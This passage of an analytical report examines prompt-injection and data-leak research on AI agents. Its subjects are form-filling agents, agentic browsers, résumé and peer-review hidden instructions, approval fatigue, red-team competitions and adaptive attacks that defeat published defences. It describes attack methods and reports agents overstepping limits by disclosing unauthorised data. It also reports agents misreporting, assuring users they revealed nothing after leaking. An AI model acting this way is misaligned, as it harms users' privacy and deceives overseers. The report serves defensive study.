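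The design accounts for the passport attack. Anthropic's *kyc-doc-parse*, the instructions for the reading step, identifies the documents as supplied by applicants and directs the model to extract data from them but never follow instructions in them. The instructions for the next step, in skills.sh's *kyc-rules*, treat the extracted record as untrusted too, a precaution that TrendAI's pipeline lacked. The model may not always follow these instructions. If it doesn't, whether a malicious passport can expose anyone else's record depends on which databases the firm that installs the template has connected.

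## Experiments with agents that fill in forms

An agent that fills in forms works for the applicant, unlike TrendAI's passport agent, which exposed a bank's records to an applicant. The form-filling agent has one person's records and enters them into websites that other people run, so the main danger is that it gives a site more information than its user intended. In experiments published in 2026, agents often did this, in some cases without any injected instruction.

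### What the agent can reach

An agent asked to apply for a bank account may need a passport scan from a folder, a free hour in a calendar for a video call, and an energy bill from a supplier's website. Giving the agent the whole folder, the whole calendar and a logged-in browser is easier than picking out those three things.

Trail of Bits (2026) points out in *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* that agents built into browsers have the same access to data and credentials as the browser itself, which people use for banking, health records and social media. If the user is already logged in to a site, the site treats the agent's clicks as the user's. Roesner and Kohlbrenner (2026) found in *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy* that some agents can even read passwords that the screen shows only as dots.

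### The same-origin policy

According to the University of Washington, browsers have kept websites apart since 1995 with a rule called the same-origin policy. A page's origin consists of three parts of its address: the scheme (such as http or https), the host name and the port number, which addresses usually leave out. Two pages share an origin only if all three match, so the encrypted and unencrypted versions of a page have different origins.

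The policy applies to scripts, the small programs that web pages run in a visitor's browser. A script from one origin cannot read data from another. For example, a malicious page open in one tab cannot read the balance of a bank account open in the next. The user can still copy the balance and paste it into the malicious page, because the policy does not restrict what users do by hand.

An agent moves data between sites much as a person does. It reads the bank's page, keeps the balance in its conversation history, and can later type it into another site. No script has read data across origins, so the browser has nothing to block. Roesner and Kohlbrenner write that if an agent can read both sites, the same-origin policy is only as strong as the agent's resistance to prompt injection. They found the conditions for such an attack in several shipped browsers.

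Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers*, measured how often agents carry data from one site to another. In their main test, a user asks the agent to do an ordinary task on a private page, such as an airline account, and then another task on a second site where an attacker has planted an instruction. They paired ten kinds of private page with five destinations (X, Discord, GitHub, Reddit and Google Forms), for 50 combinations. Nearly all the pages were synthetic, with invented personal data. A run counted as a violation only if the agent wrote exactly the data the attacker wanted.

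The study tested three open-source agents, with 100 runs per combination. It also tested two commercial browsers, Perplexity's Comet and OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas, with only three runs per combination because the researchers had to operate them by hand. Atlas, running on GPT-5.5, leaked the data in 99 of its 150 runs.

With GPT-5.4, the open-source browser BrowserOS copied private data into Google Forms in 81 to 100 per cent of runs, depending on the type of private page, but into Reddit in only 3 to 42 per cent. When an automated process revised the injected text after failures, the Reddit range rose to 31 to 73 per cent. The rates may be highest for forms because they are a natural place to put personal details. The attacker also controlled the whole form, but only a post or comment on Reddit.

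With no injected text, the agents leaked nothing when they visited two separate pages in turn. But when one page displayed another site's private page inside it, and the user asked BrowserOS to summarise the page and put the summary in a text box, BrowserOS copied the private data every time. The agent did what the user literally asked, although a user may not notice that part of a page belongs to another site.

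Wang and colleagues also built a remedy, SOPGuard, which applies the same-origin rule whenever the agent types. It attaches the page's origin as a label to everything the agent reads. When the agent summarises or calculates something, a language model identifies which labelled items were used, and the result inherits their labels. If any label differs from the destination's origin, the browser stops and prompts the user. A simpler version could skip the model and attach every label in the history to the result, but it would raise many false alarms.

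With SOPGuard, BrowserOS committed no violations on the benchmark, and tasks took about 2 to 6 per cent longer. However, a transfer stops counting as a violation once the user approves it, so the result does not show that users would refuse harmful transfers. Many legitimate forms need data from another site, and users who often see the warning may start approving transfers out of habit. Attacks aimed at the labelling step raised the violation rate slightly.

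### GapLeak and the missing answer

SOPGuard labels only what the agent reads from web pages, but forms can also have fields for information in a user's files. In *GapLeak*, Cheong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied forms that contain no injected instruction but have a field for information the user has not supplied.

The experiments distinguish between authorised sources, which the user provides for the task, and reachable sources, which are everything the agent can open, including records the user never meant it to use.

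Take a user who wants to return a purchase. The user gives the agent a note with the item's name, the purchase date and the reason for the return. The note is the authorised source. The user is also logged in to the shop, so the agent can reach the order history, address book, billing details, support messages and membership profile. The leak then develops in stages:

1. The form requires a detail that the note lacks, such as an order number.
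2. The agent could leave the field blank or ask the user. Instead it opens the order history, and perhaps other account pages.
3. Everything it reads stays in its working context, including past purchases and the names of people who received gifts.
4. The form also has optional fields, with help text that presents extra details as useful. The agent fills them in from what it has read.

The return needed only one number, but the form's owner may also have received a billing address and a relative's phone number. A shop that runs its own returns form already has most of this information. The harm is clearer when a different company handles returns, or when the form belongs to an employer or a clinic.

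Cheong and colleagues built local websites for four tasks: a job application, a product return, a travel booking and a medical intake form. They tested the agent programs Browser Use, DoBrowser and Agent-E with six models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4. Some pairings of program and model were unavailable, and DoBrowser needed a different Gemini model. The main test had 640 runs, ten for each available pairing on each task.

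### What the 37 per cent figure measures

The average unauthorised disclosure was about 37 per cent. This figure describes how much sensitive material the agents gave away in the runs where they completed the task, and does not mean that 37 per cent of runs leaked. It combines two scores. One covers the user's own data:

score = ½ × (share of sensitive categories disclosed + the same share weighted by sensitivity)

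The return task has five categories of data, with weights of 2 for order history, 2 for delivery details, 3 for membership and preferences, 4 for support history and 5 for billing. An agent that discloses order history and billing scores 42 per cent, the average of its share of the categories (two of five, or 40 per cent) and its share of the total weight (7 of 16, or 44 per cent). The average score was 36.2 per cent. A second score, the share of other people's details that the agent disclosed, such as a travelling companion's phone number, averaged 38.6 per cent.

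The agent programs' scores differed widely. DoBrowser, a commercial Chrome extension, scored between 66 and 79 per cent for the user's own data on every task except the job application. Agent-E scored 11 per cent or less on three of the four tasks, but it completed only 10 to 20 per cent of its tasks and could not leak data through forms it did not submit.

To see whether the missing detail caused the leaks, the researchers added it to the note and repeated the tests. With the complete note, Claude Haiku 4.5 disclosed none of the user's sensitive data in the return task. With the incomplete one, its disclosure score was 58.1 per cent. Cheong and colleagues call the missing detail the primary driver of disclosure, but there were exceptions. In the travel task, several models disclosed more when the note was complete. In the job application, three models invented an email address instead of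 looking for the real one. They disclosed nothing sensitive, but the form rejected the address.

The help text also had a strong effect of its own. In a version of the return task where the user gave the agent all the ordinary materials, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 2.6 per cent with neutral wording and 91.9 per cent with the persuasive wording. When the wording was neutral and the note was complete, agents finished 83.3 per cent of tasks and made no unauthorised disclosures.

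Not everything the agent did in the main test was clearly "unauthorised". The user's request told the agent to start with the note and gave the address of the full set of materials. An agent could reasonably take this as permission to look further when the note didn't contain enough information. It is harder to excuse the agent for then putting a relative's contact details into an optional field.

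### Instructions and a check before submission

Cheong and colleagues tested two written instructions as remedies. In the milder one, they told the agent that the note should normally be enough. In the stricter one, they listed the sources the agent could use and the fields it could submit, and told it to leave everything else blank.

The paper's introduction states that agents given such an instruction still disclosed information without authorisation in 77 per cent of completed tasks, but its detailed results give a much lower figure. Agents given the stricter instruction completed 29.8 per cent of all tasks, and completed 23.3 per cent of all tasks without any unauthorised disclosure, so disclosure occurred in about 22 per cent of the tasks they completed. The same calculation gives at least 75 per cent for agents with no instruction, so the instruction helped considerably.

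It also made agents less useful. Task success fell to about 30 per cent, from a baseline that the paper gives as 41.1 per cent in one place and 52.8 per cent in another. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 never completed the travel task, because the form rejected the placeholders they typed into required fields. But in the return task, the share of runs that succeeded without a leak rose from 21.7 to 56.7 per cent.

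Some of the failures were arguably correct behavior. If a form requires a detail that the agent is not allowed to look up, an agent that follows the rules cannot finish the form. In practice it could ask the user, but the study assumed that the user would not intervene.

Cheong and colleagues conclude that least privilege is necessary but not sufficient. But their experiment tested a weaker restriction than security engineers usually mean by least privilege, because only the wording of the agent's instructions changed and the agent could still open every record. Software that refused the tool call would have kept the order history out of the agent's context.

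Their own remedy, submission-time verification, lets the agent read freely and checks what it is about to send. A second language model, GPT-5.5, receives the user's note and the completed form, and marks a field as authorised if its content appears in the note or follows from it. The software then clears any optional field marked as unauthorised, but always lets required fields through, whatever they contain. The check is not deterministic, because it relies on a model's judgement rather than on ordinary code that always gives the same answer for the same input.

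In 120 runs with three models on Browser Use, the check cut the score for the user's own data from 32.4 to 1.2 per cent and the score for other people's data from 43.9 to 1.4 per cent. Task success stayed at 65 per cent because the check never changes a required field.

The exemption for required fields is also the check's main weakness. GPT-5.4 filled a required field about work experience with an employer's name and a job title that were not in the note, and the check let them through. The researchers gave the verifier the list of required fields in advance. They suggest that in practice it could read the list from the form, but the site's operator writes the form, so it would be safer to take the list from the user or from fixed rules for that kind of task. The paper reports no adaptive attack on the check.

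Cheong and colleagues doubt that human approval of the finished form would help much, because by then the form looks complete and the agent has already read the records. They did not test this. A user could still delete a field before the form was sent, especially if the screen marked the entries that came from outside the note.

### Leaks through clicks

A check on the finished form misses what the agent has already revealed to a site through its earlier choices. *AgentTell* (Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which an agent looks up a user's role in a trade union and then registers the user for an event on another site. The event site offers registration through several organisations, including the union, or without any organisation. All the options work equally well, and the user has told the agent not to reveal personal details to any website. If the agent registers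 the user through the union, it reveals the membership to the site without typing anything about it.

The benchmark has 100 tasks of this kind. The six models tested included Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, which are newer than those in GapLeak. Agents that had read the private fact chose the option that revealed it in 61.1 per cent of 7,630 sessions. They chose that option only 1.2 per cent of the time when the user's private fact was different, so a general preference for certain options cannot explain the result. In about a third of the sessions with a leak, the agent assured the user that it had disclosed nothing personal.

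Some tasks gave agents a reason to choose the specific option. One asked for resources relevant to the user, and a clinician might well want the clinicians' collection. Even so, agents often recognised the conflict. In 1,383 sessions, the agent wrote in its notes that it would not share what it had learned, but it still revealed the fact in 56.7 per cent of those sessions.

Agents also overshare on live websites with no attacker involved. In *SPILLage*, Roh, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026) ran two agent programs with three older OpenAI models on Amazon and eBay, for 1,080 runs in total. Each request mixed details relevant to the shopping task with irrelevant ones, such as a divorce. The agents revealed irrelevant details through search terms and, more often, through the filters and products they clicked.

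In a small follow-up with 13 invented shoppers, the researchers told the agent to avoid irrelevant information. Its rate of oversharing rose from 58.9 to 86.0 per cent, possibly because the instruction drew attention to the details it was meant to protect. Removing those details from the request beforehand worked better and raised task success by up to 17.9 percentage points. This supports limiting what the agent receives rather than telling it what to ignore, although 13 cases are too few to show that such instructions usually increase oversharing.

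### False login pages

In *LoginTrap*, Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) copied 80 real web pages and added a false login prompt that led to a page they controlled. They gave agents 1,175 ordinary tasks, such as finding or comparing information. On average across four models, the agents followed the false prompt in 93 per cent of tasks and entered sensitive data in 86 per cent. The attacker did not need to know what the user had asked for.

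Most of the models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, were old by late 2026. The personal data was synthetic, and the agents had received it with the task, so the study does not show that they would extract a password from a password manager. A password manager normally offers a saved password only at the address where the user saved it, and a copied page has a different address. This does not protect a password that the agent already has, such as one the user pasted into the request, because the agent can type it anywhere.

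### Simulated and live sites

Most of these experiments used simulated sites because researchers can plant a known secret, change one feature at a time and record every request without exposing real people. This makes the comparisons within a study more informative than its headline rates. For example, when Claude Haiku 4.5 disclosed far more after one detail was removed from the note, the researchers could attribute the increase to that change.

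A simulation cannot show how often real sites create the same conditions. Every form in GapLeak's main test asked for something missing from the user's note and came with persuasive help text, and nobody has counted how many real forms do both. Real sites may also have protections that the copies lack. For example, Roesner and Kohlbrenner note that an attack that displays a private page inside another page works only if the private site allows this.

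The high rates do not seem to be explained by the test pages looking artificial. When Wang and colleagues repeated part of their test on saved copies of real pages, BrowserOS with GPT-5.4 still leaked data in 40 to 98 per cent of runs. But saved copies don't change as the agent uses them, and Shahriar and colleagues caution that agents may behave differently on complex live sites.

Results can also vary greatly between live sites. Using the same agent program and model, Roh and colleagues counted 905 cases on Amazon in which a click or similar action directly revealed an irrelevant detail, but only 28 on eBay. A rate measured on one simulated shop could therefore be far too high or too low for a real one.

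## Assistants that recommend a decision, and the people who sign it off

A form-filling agent does harm by sending information to the wrong place, but some AI systems only output a score, a ranking or a recommendation. Employers use them to sort job applications, and some academics use them to review papers. An applicant who wants a favourable verdict only has to influence the system's output.

### Why removing tools does not help

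Suppose a bank's assistant reads one applicant's file and answers "accept", "refuse" or "refer to staff". It has no tools and cannot see anyone else's records, so the theft that TrendAI demonstrated is impossible. Ordinary code can also reject any other answer, but it has to let "accept" through because that is the right answer for honest applicants. This check therefore cannot stop an injection that turns "refuse" into "accept", since the assistant is allowed to give either answer.

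A written summary gives an attacker more ways to mislead the person who signs off. The assistant could leave out that the date of birth on the form differs from the one in the passport, and every remaining sentence would still be true.

### Hidden text in real documents

Some job applicants put text in their résumés that software can extract but a person cannot see. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues searched for such text in 196,682 résumés from the recruitment company hireEZ (*Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening*, 2026). Their detector flagged 2,030, about 1 per cent. In the dataset that goes back to 2019, the rate stayed between 0.6 and 0.8 per cent until the end of 2023, rose to about 1.2 per cent in 2024 and fell to 0.67 per cent in the second half of 2025.

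More than 90 per cent of the flagged résumés contained no hidden instruction. The hidden text was most often a list of skills, which would also have helped with the keyword searches that recruiters used before language models. By the study's percentages, only about 140 résumés, or one in 1,400, contained an instruction to a model. In a test of general-purpose injection detectors, two caught 7 and 5 per cent of the manipulated résumés, and a third caught 87 per cent but also flagged nearly everything else.

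The 1 per cent figure could be too high or too low, although the researchers call it a lower bound. Their hand checks suggest that about one in seven flagged résumés was a false alarm. They also checked 100 résumés that had passed both detectors and found no hidden text, but with a sample of that size, up to about 3 per cent of the résumés that passed could still contain some. The study cannot show whether the hidden text got anyone an interview, because the résumés came without hiring outcomes and the researchers chose not to test live systems.

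Academic papers contain similar attempts. *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review* (2025) lists preprints containing hidden instructions for AI reviewers to give a favourable review, and *PhantomLint* (2025) found hidden instructions in CVs, theses and a book chapter. The organisers of ICML 2025, a large machine learning conference, compared the practice to offering a reviewer a bribe (quoted in Willison, 2025). Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, has reported the first case it has seen of an injection meant to get an advert past AI review.

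A favourable verdict on such a document does not prove that the hidden text worked, because the model might have given the same verdict without it. In *I Found a Prompt Injection Attack*, Turrin describes a report on bank deposits with hidden text promoting the company that published it. Turrin asked four chatbots which company led the field, and three named the publisher, one of them with a warning about the hidden text. But Turrin did not test them with a clean copy of the report, and a company's own report may well make the company look like a leader.

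*Publish to Perish* (2025) compared a model's ratings of a paper with and without a hidden instruction taken from a real preprint. The model rated the paper very highly even without the instruction, so the test could not show that the instruction had any effect.

### Trials with a clean copy for comparison

Baxi, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Injection in Automated Résumé Screening with Large Language Models*, had two models rank pools of ten invented résumés for an IT support job, with and without text added to one of the résumés. The added text was either a line of praise or an instruction to the model, and it included no new qualifications.

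When all ten candidates were equally qualified, the instruction raised the altered résumé by an average of 4.1 places with DeepSeek-V3.2 and 2.4 places with GPT-4o mini, an OpenAI model from 2024. Praise worked just as well with DeepSeek-V3.2 but raised the résumé by only 0.6 places with GPT-4o mini.

Baxi and colleagues conclude that injection is less effective on average when candidates differ in quality, but weaker candidates who used the instruction gained more than candidates in the equal pools. In pools where half the candidates had ten years' experience and half had five, the instruction raised a less experienced candidate by 6.5 places with DeepSeek-V3.2 and 2.6 with GPT-4o mini. More experienced candidates, who had less room to rise, gained only 2.0 and 1.0 places. A gain of 6.5 places would move a candidate from eighth to first or second, ahead of people with twice the experience.

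Candidates were competing for the same top places, so the benefit shrank as more of them added text. With DeepSeek-V3.2, it approached zero once about eight in ten had done so. A higher rank helps a candidate only if it gets them past the cut-off, so *ResumeShield* (2026), a benchmark of invented résumés, counts an attack as successful only when it changes the screening outcome.

In *LLM-as-a-Reviewer*, Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026) ran 12 models on 898 real submissions to three machine learning conferences. Each model reviewed a clean copy and a copy with a hidden instruction. Among papers whose clean copies scored below 8 out of 10, the researchers counted how many rose to 8 or more with the instruction. The ranges below cover the three conferences.

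| Model | Papers scoring below 8 when clean | Share of those that rose to 8 or more |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 13–44% | 63–69% |
| GPT-4o mini | 28–70% | 26–94% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 53–99.7% | 0–8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 88–97% | 0.3–5% |

The last column can make an attack look more consequential than it was. At one conference, Gemini 3 Flash gave 87 per cent of the clean papers a score of 8 or more, so the hidden instruction raised only about 8 per cent of all papers to that level. The model's high scores for clean papers were arguably a bigger problem than the injection. GPT-5.4 scored most papers below 8, and the injection rarely changed that.

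The lending test by Roelofs and colleagues showed that results for loan files also vary by model. In medicine, Clusmann, Ferber and colleagues studied prompt injection in models used in cancer care (*Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology*, 2025), and Zhang, Qadir and colleagues studied it in models that advise surgeons (*Prompt injection attacks on vision-language models for surgical decision support*, 2026).

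### A planted instruction at a real conference

The clearest evidence that hidden text works outside the laboratory comes from conference organisers who planted it themselves. *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) describes how ICML 2026 looked for reviewers who used language models after agreeing not to. The organisers hid an instruction in every submission telling a model to include two particular phrases in its review. They drew the phrases at random from a list of 170,000, so a reviewer was very unlikely to use both by chance.

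The check caught 795 reviews, about 1 per cent of the total, by 506 reviewers, and a person verified every case. Models had followed the hidden instruction, and the reviewers had submitted the text with the planted phrases still in it. The organisers changed only the wording of reviews and did not try to change a verdict. But an author who hid a request for praise would also have relied on the model following the hidden text and the reviewer not catching its effect.

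The true number of rule-breakers was probably much higher. After the conference, Kim, Deng and colleagues surveyed reviewers and other officials and received 1,486 responses (*Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review*, 2026). Of the reviewers who had agreed to use no model, 22.5 per cent said they had used one. Other reviewers could use a model to understand a paper or polish their writing but had to judge the paper themselves, and 36.5 per cent of them reported at least one forbidden use. People may still hand a decision to a model when the rules require them to make it themselves.

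### An assistant that summarises an identity check

No published study appears to have tested whether text in an identity document can change an assistant's recommendation, or whether the reviewer who signs it off would notice. TrendAI's attack stole records and did not try to change a recommendation. The trials on résumés and papers suggest that an attack on the recommendation is possible and that its success would depend heavily on the model.

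Attackers also have an advantage in identity checks that they lack in hiring, because a bank has no fixed number of accounts to give out. A hundred applicants who used the same injection could all pass, whereas job candidates compete for a few places, so their injections cancel out when many of them cheat.

To measure the risk, a bank would need to test applications that ought to fail, with and without the injected text. Most of a typical day's applications would probably pass either way, so testing those would make the injection seem to have little effect.

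### How people treat a recommendation

The closest evidence on identity reviewers comes from experiments in which people judge whether two photographs show the same person. None of the experiments described here involved injection. People find matching faces hard even without a machine's advice. *Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams* reports that the average observer gets 10 to 30 per cent of judgements wrong when the faces are unfamiliar.

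Fysh and Bindemann (2018), in *Human–Computer Interaction in Face Matching*, showed people pairs of faces, each pair labelled on screen as the same person or two different people. Most of the labels were right. In all three experiments, people were less accurate when the label was wrong.

Mueller, Hancock and colleagues (2024), in *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches*, gave people the output of a system that was right every time. Only 10 per cent of the pairs of faces were mismatches, since most people present their own documents. No participant matched the system's perfect score, so each must have overruled it at least once. Reviewers may therefore reject good advice as well as follow bad advice.

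People also follow poor advice about job candidates. *BiasLab* (2026) describes an experiment in which people who received recommendations from a racially biased AI chose the candidates it favoured up to 90 per cent of the time. Without the AI, they chose candidates from different groups at equal rates.

A person's confidence is a poor guide to whether they have checked an agent's work properly. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people completed programming tasks with an agent whose work sometimes contained a fault that produced no visible error. They often missed the fault while feeling very confident, in some cases because they ran only generic checks that could not have revealed it.

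### Approving one tool call at a time

Many agents ask their user for permission before they run a command or change a file. After many such prompts, people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this "approval fatigue".

Anthropic later measured the effect in a coding study, reported in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). It hired 1,053 professional testers and replaced one prompt in each session with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the study was measuring. Only 143 of them, or 13.6 per cent, refused. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts.

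Anthropic published these figures to support its decision to replace most prompts with an automated check, which blocked 89 per cent of the same commands. The testers were also in a practice environment with nothing of their own to lose, so they may have been less careful than they would be at work. Even so, they caught only six commands that the check had missed, so adding human review would have raised the total caught from 937 to 943.

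In ordinary use, people approve 97 per cent of Claude Code's permission prompts. Most commands are safe, so this doesn't prove that people are careless. They reject 39 per cent of the agent's plans, although there is more in a plan to disagree with.

Even when prompts describe actions plainly, people often approve ones that go beyond the user's request. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) asked 113 people from outside the software industry to supervise a simulated assistant through 18 actions. Seven went beyond the user's request, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass. Every prompt described the action in everyday language, including any amount or recipient. People who had to decide on all 18 actions spent about eight seconds on each and approved the unrequested ones 40 per cent of the time.

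Another group first set standing rules for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data, with a choice of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each. They chose "ask" for 81 per cent of the rules. The rules cut the number of prompts to about 11 per person, but people still let through 60 per cent of the unrequested actions, nearly always by approving them when the prompt appeared. Some of these approvals may have been sensible, such as the call to the airport to confirm a flight, which almost everyone approved and many travellers would welcome. Most of the people who received a prompt about reading private messages also approved it, which is harder to explain.

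Prompts for technical work are often much less clear than Yan's. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) found that most approval prompts in commercial products show only the raw command on a single line. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that weak user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt did not show what the command would do to the files. (Some reports involved both.)

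Software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar prompts and skipping reviews when short of time. But fewer approvals do not always mean less supervision. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites usage data in which experienced Claude Code users both turned on automatic approval and interrupted the agent more often than others did.

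### What a reviewer needs to see

If a reviewer sees only the assistant's summary, a fraudulent application can look identical to an honest one, as the two refund emails do in the impossibility argument. The reviewer may notice that the summary contradicts itself, but cannot see any facts about the applicant that the assistant left out.

A reviewer who has both the passport image and the form on the screen can notice that the dates of birth differ. The reviewer still would not see hidden text, but software can find it by comparing the visible page with the text extracted from it. In their résumé study, Zhang and colleagues did this with a model that reads both images and text. About 93 per cent of the résumés it flagged contained hidden text, and each check took 25 seconds and cost just over one US cent. The comparison would not flag an instruction printed openly on the page, but the reviewer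 could read it.

A good forgery looks right to both the assistant and the reviewer, so the reviewer also needs records that the applicant could not have written, such as the passport issuer's reply about the document number. The software should show the reviewer that reply directly, because an assistant that has read the applicant's text might misreport it.

The face-matching experiments suggest that how the screen presents the assistant's opinion also matters. Reviewers could record their own judgement before they see the assistant's, so that a wrong label is less likely to sway them. A similarity score may also be safer than a bare verdict. In the experiments by Mueller and colleagues, people were equally accurate with either, but the bare verdict made them more inclined to answer "match" and overconfident about difficult pairs.

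None of this helps if reviewers approve files without looking at the evidence. A bank can test for this by adding files with known faults to the queue, much as Anthropic planted dangerous commands, and counting how many its reviewers refuse. If they did no better than Anthropic's testers, they would approve about six in every seven faulty files.

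## Red-team competitions and attack success rates

A red team attacks a system with the owner's permission to find weaknesses the owner doesn't already know about. In a red-team competition, hundreds of outsiders do this for prize money, and the organisers count how often the attacks succeed.

### Why old attacks give low rates

The easiest way to test an agent is to run a fixed set of known attacks against it. Many researchers use AgentDojo, a set of simulated settings from ETH Zurich in which an agent comes across an injection while working on an ordinary task. But developers can train a model to resist public attacks, and attackers can write new ones.

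In tests published in January 2025, CAISI attacked agents running on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then one of the models that best resisted AgentDojo's attacks. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11 per cent of the time. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then developed new attacks for this model using some of the tasks in AgentDojo's office setting, and tested them on other tasks they had set aside. The best new attack succeeded 81 per cent of the time. The new attacks also worked in the travel, banking and Slack settings, so a real attacker might not need to know much about the target's environment.

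A high success rate for old attacks shows that an agent is weak, but an agent that resists those attacks may still be vulnerable to others.

### Two competitions in 2025

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes an early large competition. From 8 March to 6 April 2025, participants attacked agents running on 22 models in 44 simulated scenarios. Of their 1.8 million attempts, over 60,000 (about 3 per cent) led an agent to violate a policy. The attempts included direct as well as indirect attacks.

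A second competition covered only indirect injection. The security company Gray Swan ran it over three weeks in late 2025 with a $40,000 prize pool. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues published the results in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (March 2026). The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models in 41 scenarios, and 8,648 attempts succeeded. Attack success rates ranged from 0.5 per cent against Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 per cent against Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

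These rates divide successful attacks by all attempts, including those participants made while still developing an attack. Participants submitted only 67,634 of their attempts to the organisers for judging. Across all models, the success rate is 3.2 per cent of all attempts and 12.8 per cent of submitted attempts.

A model with a low attack success rate can also be vulnerable across many different tasks. Participants successfully attacked Claude Opus 4.5 in 13 of the 37 scenarios in the main rounds, despite its 0.5 per cent rate. They successfully attacked Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37.

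More capable models were not reliably safer. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Moonshot's Kimi K2 had similar scores on a test of scientific knowledge, but attacks succeeded 8.5 per cent of the time against Gemini and 4.8 per cent against Kimi. Dziemian and colleagues think a developer's training methods matter more than a model's general ability. Some of these researchers work for OpenAI, Anthropic or Meta, whose models were tested. The organisers hid the models' names from participants, which made it harder for anyone to favour or target a particular company.

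### Attacks that the user does not notice

In most scenarios of Gray Swan's indirect-injection competition, an attack counted only if the agent carried out the harmful action and concealed it from the user. In one scenario, a user asks an assistant to check for urgent emails. Text in a marketing email leads the assistant to mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. The summary looks ordinary, so the user misses the deadline.

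The organisers used ordinary code to compare the agent's actions with the attacker's goal, and a language model to score the agent's final message for signs that something had gone wrong. Thirty-two scenarios used both checks, seven used only the code and two used only the language model.

The published rates are lower than the rates of harmful action because an attack must also meet the concealment condition to count as successful. Gemini 2.5 Pro carried out the harmful action in about 16 per cent of attempts, and about 53 per cent of those also passed the check on the final message, which gives the published rate of 8.5 per cent. For Claude Opus 4.5, only 23.7 per cent of harmful actions passed this check, so it must have carried out the action in roughly 2 per cent of attempts.

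Concealment matters most when a user could correct the harm if they noticed the attack, for example by opening the missing email. It matters less when an agent sends payments or copies records while nobody is watching. The customers whose details leaked in TrendAI's passport demonstration would never have seen the agent's messages, so the higher rate is the relevant one for a system like that.

### Transfer between models

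After the competition, the organisers reran 2,679 of the successful attacks on every model. The attacks that had worked on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded against the other models 44 to 81 per cent of the time. None of the attacks that had worked on Alibaba's Qwen3 VL succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5, and only 1 per cent succeeded against Claude Sonnet 4.5. Only 44 of the rerun attacks had originally worked on Claude Opus 4.5, but the other models showed a similar pattern. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* also stresses that attacks tended to transfer from more robust models to less robust ones and not the other way round.

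A company that tests a robust model with attacks collected on weak ones will therefore get a low attack success rate, even if the model has serious weaknesses of its own. The same problem affects comparisons between old and new models. Of the collected attacks, 16 per cent succeeded against Google's Gemini 3 Pro and 45 per cent against the older Gemini 2.5 Pro. Gemini 3 Pro may well be more robust, but participants had developed some of the attacks against Gemini 2.5 Pro and none against Gemini 3 Pro.

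Some attacks needed almost no changes to work in other scenarios and against other models. One group of nearly identical attacks succeeded in 21 of the 41 scenarios and against nine models. An attacker who finds such an attack can reuse it on many companies' agents.

### Adaptive attacks on published defences

Competitions mostly test models as their developers release them, but companies can add their own defences. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, October 2025) tested 12 published defences, ten meant to stop prompt injection and two meant to stop users from getting harmful material out of a model. Most of the defences had reported attack success rates near zero in their original tests.

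The researchers used adaptive attacks, which they designed for each defence and revised after failures. They got past all 12 defences, most of them more than 90 per cent of the time. The results for eight of the injection defences were:

| Defence | How it works | Success rate of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks the untrusted text so that the model will not follow instructions in it | Above 95% |
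| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | Above 95% |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model to resist injections | 96% |
| Protect AI, Prompt Guard and Model Armor | Filter out text that looks like an injection | Above 90% |
| PIGuard | Filters out text that looks like an injection | 71% |
| MELON | Runs the agent again without the user's request and looks for the same tool calls | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the defence |

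The success rate of AgentDojo's fixed attacks had been as low as 1 per cent against the first two defences and 2 per cent against MetaSecAlign. The figures for MELON show that secrecy gives only modest protection, since the attack worked most of the time even when the attacker knew nothing about the defence.

Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers a lot of computing power, because they wanted to know whether each defence could fail, not how much effort it would take. Attackers targeting a filter also saw its score after each try, which a company would not normally show to outsiders. The rates in the table are therefore higher than most attackers could expect. They are also hard to compare, because the researchers used different tests for different defences.

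People did even better than the automated attacks. More than 500 took part in a competition that formed part of the study. On a selection of scenarios and defences, the participants succeeded in every case, while an automated search succeeded in 69 per cent. However, the participants' result counts a scenario as broken if any one of them broke it.

Nasr and colleagues still recommend filters as one layer of defence, because they are easy to install and stop some crude attacks. All 12 defences depend on a model at some point, so the results do not apply to ordinary software that limits tool calls. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* argues that such software needs its own adaptive tests.

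### Training on more attacks

One response is to collect successful attacks and train the model to resist them. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that training on a larger collection can produce a weaker defence.

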